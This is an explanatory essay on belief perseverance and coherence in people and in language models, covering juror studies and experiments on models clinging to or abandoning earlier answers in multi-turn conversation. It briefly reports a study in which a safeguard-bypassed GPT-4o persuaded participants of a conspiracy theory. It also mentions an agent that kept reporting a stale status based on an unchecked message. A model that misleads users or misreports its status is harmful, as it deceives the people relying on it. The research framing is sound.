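If confidence comes from coherence, hearing less evidence could make someone more confident, because there is less to reconcile. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) tested this in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, using six legal cases. In one, a union representative insisted on talking to employees on the shop floor of a drugstore, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and he sued for false arrest. The students in the study all read a neutral summary, and then some read arguments from one side only while others read both. All of them predicted how many of 20 people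 who had read both sides would vote for the plaintiff.

The students who read only one side's arguments knew they were missing the other side's. The researchers told them repeatedly that the voters had seen both, and the unseen arguments contained no new facts. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5 and those who read both predicted 11.3.

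Each student also gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number. Students who had read only one side gave narrower ranges than those who had read both (10.4 votes against 11.1), although they had less information and should have been less certain. Their predictions were less accurate than those of the fully informed students if they had read only the plaintiff's side, and about as accurate if they had read only the defendant's. The difference in confidence was small, but it appeared again when actors delivered longer arguments on video (7.9 votes against 8.6). The predictions were also more biased on video than on paper.

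Much of this bias disappeared among students who, before making their predictions, rated whether the unseen arguments would be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The gap between the plaintiff-only and defendant-only predictions was 2.7 votes with this question and 7.1 without it. On average, the students rated the other side as only slightly weaker, so they had not been dismissing it, and apparently had not thought about it before they were asked.

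In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman called this pattern "what you see is all there is". He argued that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them, and that their confidence reflects how coherent the story is, with little allowance for what is missing. The phrase somewhat overstates the results, because the students' ranges still covered about half the scale, and most of those asked in the last experiment said that seeing both sides would make them more confident. They seem to have understood that missing evidence matters in general without allowing for it in their own estimates.

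### Evidence that shifts towards the verdict

In the story model, jurors fill gaps in the evidence. People also change how they interpret the evidence they have. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked students to rate a set of arguments individually, before they knew of any case. The students then read a difficult legal case in which those arguments and some rival analogies supported different verdicts, reached a verdict and rated the arguments again. Their ratings shifted to fit the verdict, rising for arguments that supported it and falling for those that opposed it.

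Holyoak and Simon also gave different students different information on one point. Simon and colleagues (2004) report that students more often decided for the side the information favoured, and that their views shifted on all the other points too, including some unrelated to it. The students were highly confident even though the case was difficult. Most of the shift happened before they had committed to a verdict, so it was more than a justification they made up afterwards.

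Holyoak and Simon explain the shifts with a network in which every claim, including the verdict, has a level of acceptance a between −1 and 1. A link between claims i and j has a positive weight w if they support each other and a negative weight if they conflict. The network adjusts the levels of acceptance to make the total fit as high as it can:

fit = Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

The links work in both directions. Evidence that the defendant had a motive makes people more likely to accept that he is guilty. Accepting his guilt then makes them more likely to accept anything else linked to it, such as the honesty of a witness against him, even though motive and honesty have no direct link.

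Some of these shifts are rational. If new evidence makes guilt more likely, a witness who claims to have seen the crime is more likely to be telling the truth. But a juror should not then treat the witness's improved credibility as a further reason to convict, since that would count the new evidence twice. Other shifts are hard to defend, such as finding a legal analogy more apt because one already leans towards the side it supports.

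*The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports later experiments with another complex case, in which the same pattern of shifts appeared when the researchers changed the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof. When participants changed their decision, their assessment of the facts changed to match. Someone who rechecks a conclusion against the evidence may therefore be relying on ratings of that evidence that the conclusion has already altered. This differs from keeping a belief after its evidence has been discredited, because here the evidence still stands but people misjudge its strength.

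### When coherence supports truth

Dunwoody (2009), in *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, distinguishes two standards for a judgment, coherence with other judgments and correspondence with the facts. "Coherent" has another meaning in probability theory, where someone's probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. The students who ranked the feminist bank teller first gave the answer that made a coherent story, but their probabilities were incoherent if they meant probability in the mathematical sense.

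Coherence has some bearing on truth. Suppose the defendant who may have come to the scene to collect a debt had an overall probability of 0.5 of collecting debts that night. If his presence and the debt collecting were unrelated, the probability of both would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The causal connection raises it to 0.42. A connected story is thus more probable than an unconnected one whose parts are individually just as likely, but never more probable than its least likely part. Contradiction is more decisive than coherence, because an account that contradicts itself must contain at least one false claim.

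Coherence can do much more when the parts of a story come from different sources. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that a certain kind of report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. Two of them give

1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 16/25 = 0.64

If the second report merely copies the first, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so it multiplies the odds by 1:

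1/9 × 4 × 1 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13 ≈ 0.31

The two reports agree perfectly in both cases, but only independent agreement makes the claim more likely than not. Reports are independent here if, once the truth of the claim is fixed, one has no effect on the chance of the other. In one intermediate case, each source reports the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, and the second source has an even chance of copying the first. Given the first report, the second is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the probability of the claim comes to 0.40.

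### The dispute over coherence as a guide to truth

Philosophers have argued over how strongly this kind of agreement supports a claim. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), C. I. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. He held that their agreement could make the story highly probable, even though nobody should believe any one of them alone.

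Agreement between independent witnesses can be strong evidence even when each witness is unreliable. Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the right person 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. A person named by one witness has a 30% chance of being guilty. If two independent witnesses name the same person, the chance rises to about 95%, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same wrong name.

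Lewis assumed that each report had some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour argued in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that even if no report had any credibility by itself, independent reports could keep agreeing until their truth was the only good explanation. He wanted this result because he was defending the view, which he later gave up, that beliefs are justified by their coherence with one another and need no foundation outside the system of beliefs.

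Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005) rejects the argument. If every witness picks a name at random, an accusation is equally likely whether the accused is guilty or innocent. Each report then multiplies the odds of guilt by 1, and a thousand matching reports would leave the probability at 1%. A defender of BonJour can reply that a thousand matching reports would be strong evidence that the witnesses weren't guessing. But that reply requires some starting probability that the witnesses are reliable, and in the simplest models this already gives each report a little credibility of its own.

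When sources are independent and partly reliable, whether a more coherent set of claims is always more likely to be true depends on how one measures coherence. Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if they were unrelated. The defendant's presence and his debt score 0.42 / 0.30 = 1.4. Two statements that name the same suspect out of 100 score 0.01 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 100, though before anyone testifies they have only a 1% chance of being true. A fair comparison has to hold prior probability and the reliability of the sources fixed.

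Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), proved that even then no measure can rank every set of claims so that the more coherent set is always the more probable. Olsson proved a similar result and took it as a reason to stop treating coherence as a guide to truth. But Bovens and Hartmann concluded that coherence is a partial guide, because some pairs of sets can be ranked by coherence and others cannot.

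For a juror, the more pressing problem is whether the parts of a story have independent support. If the juror supplied a motive to complete the story, its fit is not evidence, because the juror chose it to fit. Similarly, if a witness seems honest only because the defendant already seems guilty, the testimony adds nothing to the case against the defendant. Statements in an agent's trajectory can also agree without adding evidence. The 81 replies about waiting for Alex Turner all matched, but they all relied on the same unchecked message.

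## Belief perseverance in people and attachment to earlier answers in models

The students in Holyoak and Simon's experiments misjudged evidence that had not been discredited. People can also keep a belief after learning that the evidence behind it was worthless, which psychologists call belief perseverance. An agent that keeps acting on a refuted premise seems to be doing the same thing. Experiments on language models have had more mixed results. Models tend to keep an answer when they can see that they gave it earlier, but they often abandon it too easily when someone disagrees.

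### Four ways of sticking with an idea

Suppose an engineer sees a chart of an overloaded database and concludes that the database is slowing down her company's website. Then she learns that the chart came from another company. If she keeps blaming the database without other evidence, she is showing belief perseverance.

Other biases could affect the same engineer. Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that supports one's view and to read unclear evidence in its favour. She might search only the database's logs, not the network's, and treat every vague warning as proof. Anchoring is the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. If a colleague suggested at random that a repair might take 40 hours, her own estimate would drift towards 40. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing plan because of what one has already put in. She might spend a second week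 rebuilding the database so as not to waste the first.

*CogBias* (2026) traces anchoring to a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, and escalation to work by Staw in 1976. Psychologists don't always distinguish belief perseverance from confirmation bias, and Greenwald (1986) counts persistence in discredited hypotheses as a form of the latter. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. An engineer who never opens the network logs needs more evidence, while one who still believes the other company's chart needs to give up a conclusion.

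### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 204 female students. The students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers then told them they had done well or badly, but had assigned the scores at random beforehand. They later explained this to some of the students, who understood the explanation. Among these students, those given good scores still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better in future, than those given bad scores.

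Other students watched the test and overheard the debriefing, and they made the same mistake about the person they had watched. Vanity can't explain the observers' mistake, since they had no scores of their own. The test-takers' false impressions of themselves generally disappeared when Ross and colleagues also explained belief perseverance to them.

A false score might have reminded the students of real successes or failures, which would be a fair reason to change their view of themselves. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) chose the less personal question of whether people who like taking risks make good firefighters. Each student read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half the students read that the successful one had preferred risky choices on a questionnaire, and the other half read that he had preferred cautious ones. In the debriefing,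 the researchers said that they had made up the cases, had given other students the opposite ones, and didn't know the true relationship themselves.

In the second of two experiments, some of the 60 students also wrote an explanation of the pattern before the debriefing. All 60 then predicted how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters would choose the risky option on five new problems. The table shows the percentage for successful firefighters minus the percentage for unsuccessful ones, so a positive number means the students linked risk-taking with success.

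| | Read that risk-takers succeed | Read that cautious people succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |
| Debriefing, no explanation | 26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |

After the debriefing, 45% of the original gap remained among students who had not written an explanation, compared with 84% among those who had. The 84% figure may be too high, because the students in the top row had not written explanations, and writing one may have strengthened the belief before the researchers discredited it. Each group had only ten students, and on a similar question about firefighters' choices in general, the effect of explaining was not statistically significant by itself.

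Anderson and colleagues propose that an explanation stops depending on the evidence that prompted it. A student who pictured a bold firefighter rescuing people from a burning building while a timid one stands by has a reason to expect risk-takers to succeed. That reason does not refer to the two made-up cases the student read, so discrediting the cases does not weaken it. Students who read the opposite cases imagined a firefighter who weighed the dangers before acting, which sounds just as convincing. One student from the pro-risk group warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative".

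The first experiment offers some support for this mechanism. Some students had given a general reason why risk-taking or caution should help, while others had only restated what the two cases showed. The belief persisted more strongly among those who had given a general reason. The second experiment found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

### The warehouse fire

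Corrections in ordinary life are rarely as thorough as a debriefing. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had students read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later that the closet had been empty. A control group read only that the closet was empty. Both groups remembered the text about equally well, but the first group referred to the flammable materials more often when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

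Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four answers, one of which relied on the flammable materials. The control group gave those answers 15.8 points out of a possible 60, close to the 15 that an even spread would give. Those who had read the false message and its correction gave them 21.7. The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half of the 1.52 in the original experiment.

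Other replications have had mixed results. Laurent and colleagues describe one by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) in which the control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas cylinders had been empty. Both groups then mentioned the paint and gas equally often. The correction may have worked, or a denial that names the paint and gas may be enough to put them in readers' minds. Across the literature the effect is generally small, and corrections reduce belief even if they don't remove it.

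Johnson and Seifert also found that a correction works better when it supplies another cause. A reader told only that the closet was empty has no explanation for the fire. If the police add that it was arson, the reader can replace the old explanation. In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, Johnson and Seifert predicted that discredited information would have more influence if it gave an account its causal structure than if the account merely mentioned it.

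A detailed rebuttal can have a larger effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards bypassed argued for a conspiracy theory, and participants came to believe it more. The researchers then revealed that the chatbot had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the conversation. The rebuttals gave people new reasons to doubt the theory, so a bare retraction might not have worked as well.

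### When holding on is reasonable

Suppose someone thinks a claim has a probability of 0.5, then reads a report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 0.8. If the report turns out to be invented, it would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so

P(claim | report, and the report was invented) = P(claim) = 0.5

A reader could reasonably end up above 0.5 for two reasons. One is that the correction may be mistaken. If the reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the report was sound, the probability should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. This could justify still giving the report some weight in the warehouse story, where one police message contradicts another. It offers little justification in the firefighter experiment, where the researchers admitted to inventing the cases.

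The other reason is that discredited evidence can lead someone to better evidence. Anderson and colleagues point out that a made-up case might make people notice a real causal mechanism, or remember facts they had given too little weight. If such a fact is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, a probability that started at 0.5 should settle at about 0.67, even after the report is discredited.

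This defence holds only if the person would not have found an equally good reason for the opposite claim, and the firefighter experiment suggests that they would have. Students found persuasive reasons for whichever pattern they read about, so finding one was weak evidence of which pattern was true. Anderson and colleagues conclude that perseverance can be reasonable in particular cases, but that this does not explain their results in general, because risk-taking can't both help and harm a firefighter's chances.

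An agent should likewise keep a premise that loses one of several independent sources, but drop it if the only remaining support is an explanation the agent wrote to fit the lost source.

### Hiding a model's first answer

Researchers can delete a model's earlier answer from its context, but they can't erase a person's memory of choosing an answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to test whether a model's first answer itself influences its next response. The experiment does not test belief perseverance in the strict sense, because nothing discredits the evidence for the first answer.

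Kumaran and colleagues asked a model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. In a second turn, the model was shown the same question with advice attributed to another language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, between 50% and 100%, and gave a final answer. The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". They ran 2,000 questions through each of 36 combinations of these conditions, mainly on Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google.

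Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Some of the changes in the hidden condition happened by chance, because an uncertain model that can't see its first answer will sometimes pick the other one. When the adviser gave no answer, GPT-4o switched in 35.2% of cases with its first answer hidden and in 0.7% with it visible. Gemma never switched under the same advice condition when its first answer was visible.

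Visible answers also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although they gave it no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues tested several explanations. Gemma was not just copying, because on a simple task about even numbers it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own. Having to recall the latitudes from training while its answer was visible did not explain the effect either, because the effect was about as strong with fictional cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt.

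The effect vanished when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Gemma then switched in 31.3% of cases with the first answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer because the answer is its own. But the new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may have made its answer seem less trustworthy.

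### Stubborn and too easily swayed

The same models reacted too strongly to disagreement. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.8, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the model's answer should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

The model should become less confident here but keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma shifted its confidence after opposing advice by an average of 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule allows. A shift of that size would lower the probability in this case to about 0.37, and the model would switch. Agreeing advice shifted Gemma's confidence by 1.10 times the correct amount, so there was no sign of confirmation bias. Even when an adviser was right only half the time on two-way questions, and so provided no useful information, Gemma switched to the adviser's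 answer more often than not if its own confidence was below 0.77.

The table shows the share of cases in which each model abandoned its first answer after disagreement, and how far its confidence moved compared with the change Bayes' rule prescribes.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Shift compared with Bayes' rule, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
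| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured |

Stubbornness and over-sensitivity can coexist because they have different triggers. A visible answer raises a model's confidence too much, and disagreement lowers it too much. When both were present, the two errors largely cancelled out in Gemma, leaving its confidence about 0.09 above the correct level. In GPT-4o the effect of disagreement was stronger, and confidence ended about 0.25 too low. GPT-4o would therefore seem too easily swayed if it were only ever challenged, and stubborn if it were only asked to reconsider.

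Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to others, but deference alone can't explain why models also favour their own answers. The figures are a poor guide to how today's agents behave, because these models are all old by now and choosing between two latitudes is very different from running a project.

### An agent's own searches and investments

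Agents often have to judge the results of their own actions. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 245 web searches whose results were clearly irrelevant, so the right next step was to search again. In one version of the test, the conversation history showed the model making the search, while in the other the same results appeared as outside information. Models were significantly more likely to persist with the irrelevant results when the search appeared to be their own.

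The benchmark used searches prepared in advance, so models became attached to queries they hadn't written when the history presented those queries as their own. Only one of the two versions also presented the results as the output of a tool, and this difference in format may account for part of the effect.

An agent's expectations about its actions may also matter. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examines 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household ignored what they had just observed. The agents had no strong belief about the relevant fact before acting. They formed a strong, false belief after acting but before seeing the result, and they kept it after seeing the result. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had gone wrong, so the sample doesn't show how common the pattern is.

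The evidence that models escalate their commitment to an earlier action is weaker. In Staw's original experiment, people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had $20 million to split between two divisions of a company. The model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million when it had chosen that division earlier, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. The difference is small and in the opposite direction from the human result.

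Two copies of the model escalated in 99.2% of trials when they decided together as equals, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other advised. In another version, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years and whose stock options depended on it. It gave that division an average of 69% of the money. It is hard to tell whether past investment mattered at all, because the stock options gave the character a selfish reason to fund the division, and Barkett and colleagues added a divorce, college fees and a threat to his job at the same time. *CogBias* also cites a 2024 study in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned money already spent.

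### Taking evidence back from a model

The closest counterpart to the firefighter experiment would give a model some evidence, retract it, and ask for an answer. Researchers could run the same model on the same question without the evidence, and again with the evidence left in place. The share of the influence that survives would be

(answer after retraction − answer without the evidence) / (answer with the evidence − answer without it)

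A value of 0 would mean that the retraction worked completely, and 1 that it had no effect. Several experiments from 2026 come close to this design, but each leaves out part of it or tests something slightly different.

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain. He then changed one premise and asked again. Qwen3-1.7B was right in every case when a new premise supported the conclusion, but in none when he removed a supporting premise or added one that defeated the conclusion. When its first answer was right but the changed premise called for a different one, it kept the old answer 60% of the time.

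Some of this apparent perseverance has a simpler explanation. Once the supporting premise is removed, the correct answer is "uncertain", and neither Qwen3-1.7B nor the larger Qwen3-4B gave that answer to any of the revised questions. A model that never answers "uncertain" will fail these cases whether or not it is attached to its first answer. Phi-4-mini, which did use "uncertain", got two-thirds of the removal cases right. The samples were very small, with 20 or 30 cases per model.

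Some researchers leave the misleading information in place and instruct the model to disregard it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models grading work moved towards earlier scores even when told to disregard them. This resembles continued influence, though a pull towards a number could equally be anchoring. The paper also cites a case in which model judges often ignored a wrong reference answer.

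People have trouble with such instructions too. Jurors, for example, remain influenced by testimony that a judge has told them to disregard. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found no such influence in eight models that had to apply written rules to cases containing irrelevant personal stories. But the models ignored the stories even when they weren't explicitly told to, so the experiment can't show whether they could discard information that had already swayed them.

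Other models have the opposite problem and accept almost any correction, whether it is true or false. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested small models that had adopted a false claim. A true correction without evidence restored the right answer in 108 of 115 cases. When the correction was false, only 24 of 115 answers were right, even though the prompt also contained verified evidence for the truth. Of 115 answers that had been correct from the start, only 22 stayed correct after a false correction.

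*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) likewise found no entrenchment. Models used a series of experiments to search for promising candidates, and they abandoned most of their prior beliefs as soon as the first data arrived. The researchers inferred those beliefs from the models' written reasoning, which may not match what determined their choices.

Models also fail to act on a retraction because they lack the skill to do so. Abouzahra (2026), in *NAQD Env*, gave three small models prepared plans and then withdrew the facts or permissions behind some of the actions. The models suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have. However, further training on examples raised one model's rate of correct decisions from about half to 83–92%. A missing skill explains that improvement better than a persistent belief does.

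An agent with long-term memory may not recognise a retraction. A user who mentions a new job in another city makes the stored restaurant suggestions out of date without saying so. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice such indirect changes, and *PACMI* (2026) cites it as evidence that they often don't. A model may also never have learned of a retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models about 161 prominent retracted papers, and they answered that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. Looking the papers up online would fix that, whereas belief perseverance means keeping a belief after learning of the retraction.

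### How far the comparison with people goes

The closest human parallel is attachment to one's own choices. People favour an option more once they believe they chose it, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's attachment depended on the same thing. The firefighter mechanism could plausibly operate in agents too. An agent often writes an explanation of a tool result, and the explanation stays in its context, with nothing to mark it as unsupported, after a later result shows that the earlier one was wrong. This could be tested, as in the warehouse fire experiment, by comparing a bare retraction ("the fault is not in this file") with one that supplies a replacement ("the fault is in the settings").

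The comparison is weaker for causes. One account of continued influence is that people remember both the false information and its correction, but don't always recall the correction when they need it. A model with both in its context doesn't have to recall either, though it may still give them the wrong weight. Deleting a model's first answer from its context removes the answer's influence, and there is no equivalent for a person. Attachment to an earlier answer also differs from self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new errors more likely, because a model can become attached to a correct answer too.

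People and models also respond differently to a challenge. The students in the debriefing experiments changed their minds too little when the researchers discredited the evidence, while Gemma and GPT-4o changed their answers too much when an adviser merely disagreed. But for most of a run, nobody disagrees with an agent. It reads its own earlier statements alongside results it has to interpret for itself, which is closer to the condition in which Gemma saw its answer, got no advice and never switched. The agent waiting for Alex Turner read more and more of its own replies and no message contradicting them. A single message from Mike Chen pointing out the mistake might have ended the wait.

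## Early assumptions and the effect of a model's own output on its next steps

The agent's own replies may have helped keep it waiting for Alex Turner. Researchers have begun to measure such effects by changing only a model's earlier words.

### How a guess becomes an input

Suppose an agent looking for a bug writes at step 2, "The fault is probably in the payment module." At step 3 that sentence is part of its context. If it then writes, "Next I will fix the payment module," the context at step 4 contains the guess twice, the second time without "probably".

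Writing a guess down does not make it more likely to be true, so a model that gave it a probability of 0.6 beforehand should still give it 0.6 afterwards. (Working through a calculation in writing is different, since the result may deserve more confidence than a first impression.) But models learn largely from text by people, who usually have some reason for what they write, even if the reader can't see it. Predicting such text well means treating a statement as evidence of what its writer knew. A model that reads its own guesses this way will become more confident in them without new evidence.

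That explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits *Pigeonholing* (2026), which found that models became more confident after seeing answers in their context, even wrong ones, and often repeated wrong answers from earlier turns. The researchers picked some of those wrong answers at random, so the models need not have assigned them a high probability beforehand.

A single word can be enough to shift a later answer. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong filled in the first answer on the model's behalf and compared the second answers after a "yes" and after a "no":

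coupling = log-odds("yes" to question 2 | "yes" to question 1) − log-odds("yes" to question 2 | "no" to question 1)

A coupling of 0 would mean that the first answer had no effect on the log-odds of "yes" in the second, which are the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Across 3,600 pairs, the first answer shifted the second. Most of the shift depended on one direction in the model's internal numbers, and removing it left at most 17% of the effect in any model.

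In the main version of the experiment, the model played a randomly chosen adult taking an opinion survey. Someone who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it demanding, so part of the first answer's influence on the second was legitimate. Some first answers pushed the second towards agreement, but others pushed it the opposite way. In one model, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the context) reversed the effect.

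An error in a model's written reasoning doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in one step of a correct chain of reasoning and had the model continue from there. The model reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45.3% of cases and corrected it in another 26.9%. The error led to a wrong answer in the remaining 27.8%.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

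An early guess can do more damage when the facts that would correct it arrive later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a user asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will calculate three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour and needs five hours.

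The experiment covered 600 instructions in six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, arithmetic and summaries. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each condition, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived complete in one message. Putting all the pieces into one message as a list preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording alone did not explain the drop.

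The models lost consistency more than ability. For each instruction, Laban and Hayashi measured a model's best-case performance as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Best-case performance fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, so the same model might solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next. Two models that reason before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others.

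Laban and Hayashi conclude that models fill in missing details with assumptions, propose a full solution too soon, and then keep relying on it after the user has supplied the real details. In programming and arithmetic, conversations scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when the first full answer came in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Final answers also tended to be longer when the user gave the instructions in pieces than when the user gave them all at once. Even among correct programs, those written from instructions given in pieces were 27% longer, as one would expect if models keep adding to an old draft.

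These are correlations, and some tasks may both invite early answers and be harder to finish. A further test on two models and four tasks provides stronger evidence. In one version, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every message. In another, the user restated everything in one extra message at the end.

| How the user gave the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
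| All at once, as a list of pieces | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then everything restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the whole instruction, yet GPT-4o scores 14 points lower than when it receives the list with no conversation before it. Missing information can't explain that gap, so something in the earlier conversation must be lowering the score. This test doesn't show whether the cause is the model's replies, the user's fragments or the conversation's length.

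Translation was an exception. The two models translated a German document about as well when the user supplied it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. A translated sentence usually stays correct when the next one arrives, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the answer.

### Is early guessing a mistake?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that it is reasonable for a model with half an instruction to assume what a typical user would want and offer a provisional answer. Their reason is that developers train models to be helpful and often penalise evasive replies. They argue that conversations fail because the model misreads what the particular user means. For example, a user who dislikes an answer may just add another detail, and the model treats the lack of an objection as approval.

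People make the same inference. In Stalnaker's terms, an assumption that nobody challenges tends to enter the common ground. The simulated users in these experiments revealed further details but did not correct the model's assumptions, so they gave it less help than many real users would.

Liu and colleagues express the argument as a sum over the things I that the user might want, given the conversation so far, C, and the model's response, R:

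P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is the model's skill at a clearly stated task, and the second is its estimate of what the user wants. The researchers argue that piecemeal conversation damages only this estimate. They add that neither larger models nor better training can solve the problem alone, because users leave things out.

To test this, they reran four of the six tasks on newer models, with the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2 fell from above 90 to 48.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 94.7 to 60.8 even in its thinking mode. They then added a "mediator", a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the first model to answer. This raised average scores by 20 to 24 points, although no model regained its full score. Summaries and a memory tool added only 1 to 3 points for GPT-4o-mini.

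The point about missing information holds for the early turns, but by the end of these conversations the user has stated every detail. The mediator recovers these details from the same transcript, guided by rules drawn from a few past examples. It also keeps the first model from seeing its own earlier answers, and one of its rules is to use only what the user said and ignore the AI's responses. The mediator's success therefore fits Laban and Hayashi's diagnosis just as well.

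Training also seems to help more than Liu and colleagues suggest. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to behave the same way when instructions arrive piece by piece in a conversation as they already did with complete instructions, and says this method can largely close the gap.

Still, a provisional answer is often useful, and a user can correct it. The model accepts a premise on trial, as Bratman's climber might put a foot on the lowest rung, and goes wrong if it keeps the premise after the missing detail arrives. Acting early is harder to defend when the formal preconditions for the action have not been met. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) found that models produced commands or other executable content in such cases, and that a thinking mode helped only a little.

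### Removing the model's own replies

Researchers can separate the effect of a model's replies from the effect of the user's fragmented messages by removing only the replies. Şenol (2026) did this in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* with 48 of the piecemeal arithmetic problems. The table shows the share of these problems each model solved by the last turn.

| Model | With its earlier replies | With user messages only |
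|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama 4 Scout was not statistically significant. At each turn, the models had to either give an answer or state that they needed more information. When Mistral-7B could see its own earlier replies, it tended to keep asking for information on the last turn, even though it had everything by then. Like the agent waiting for Alex Turner, it kept reporting a status that no longer made sense, rather than defending an early solution.

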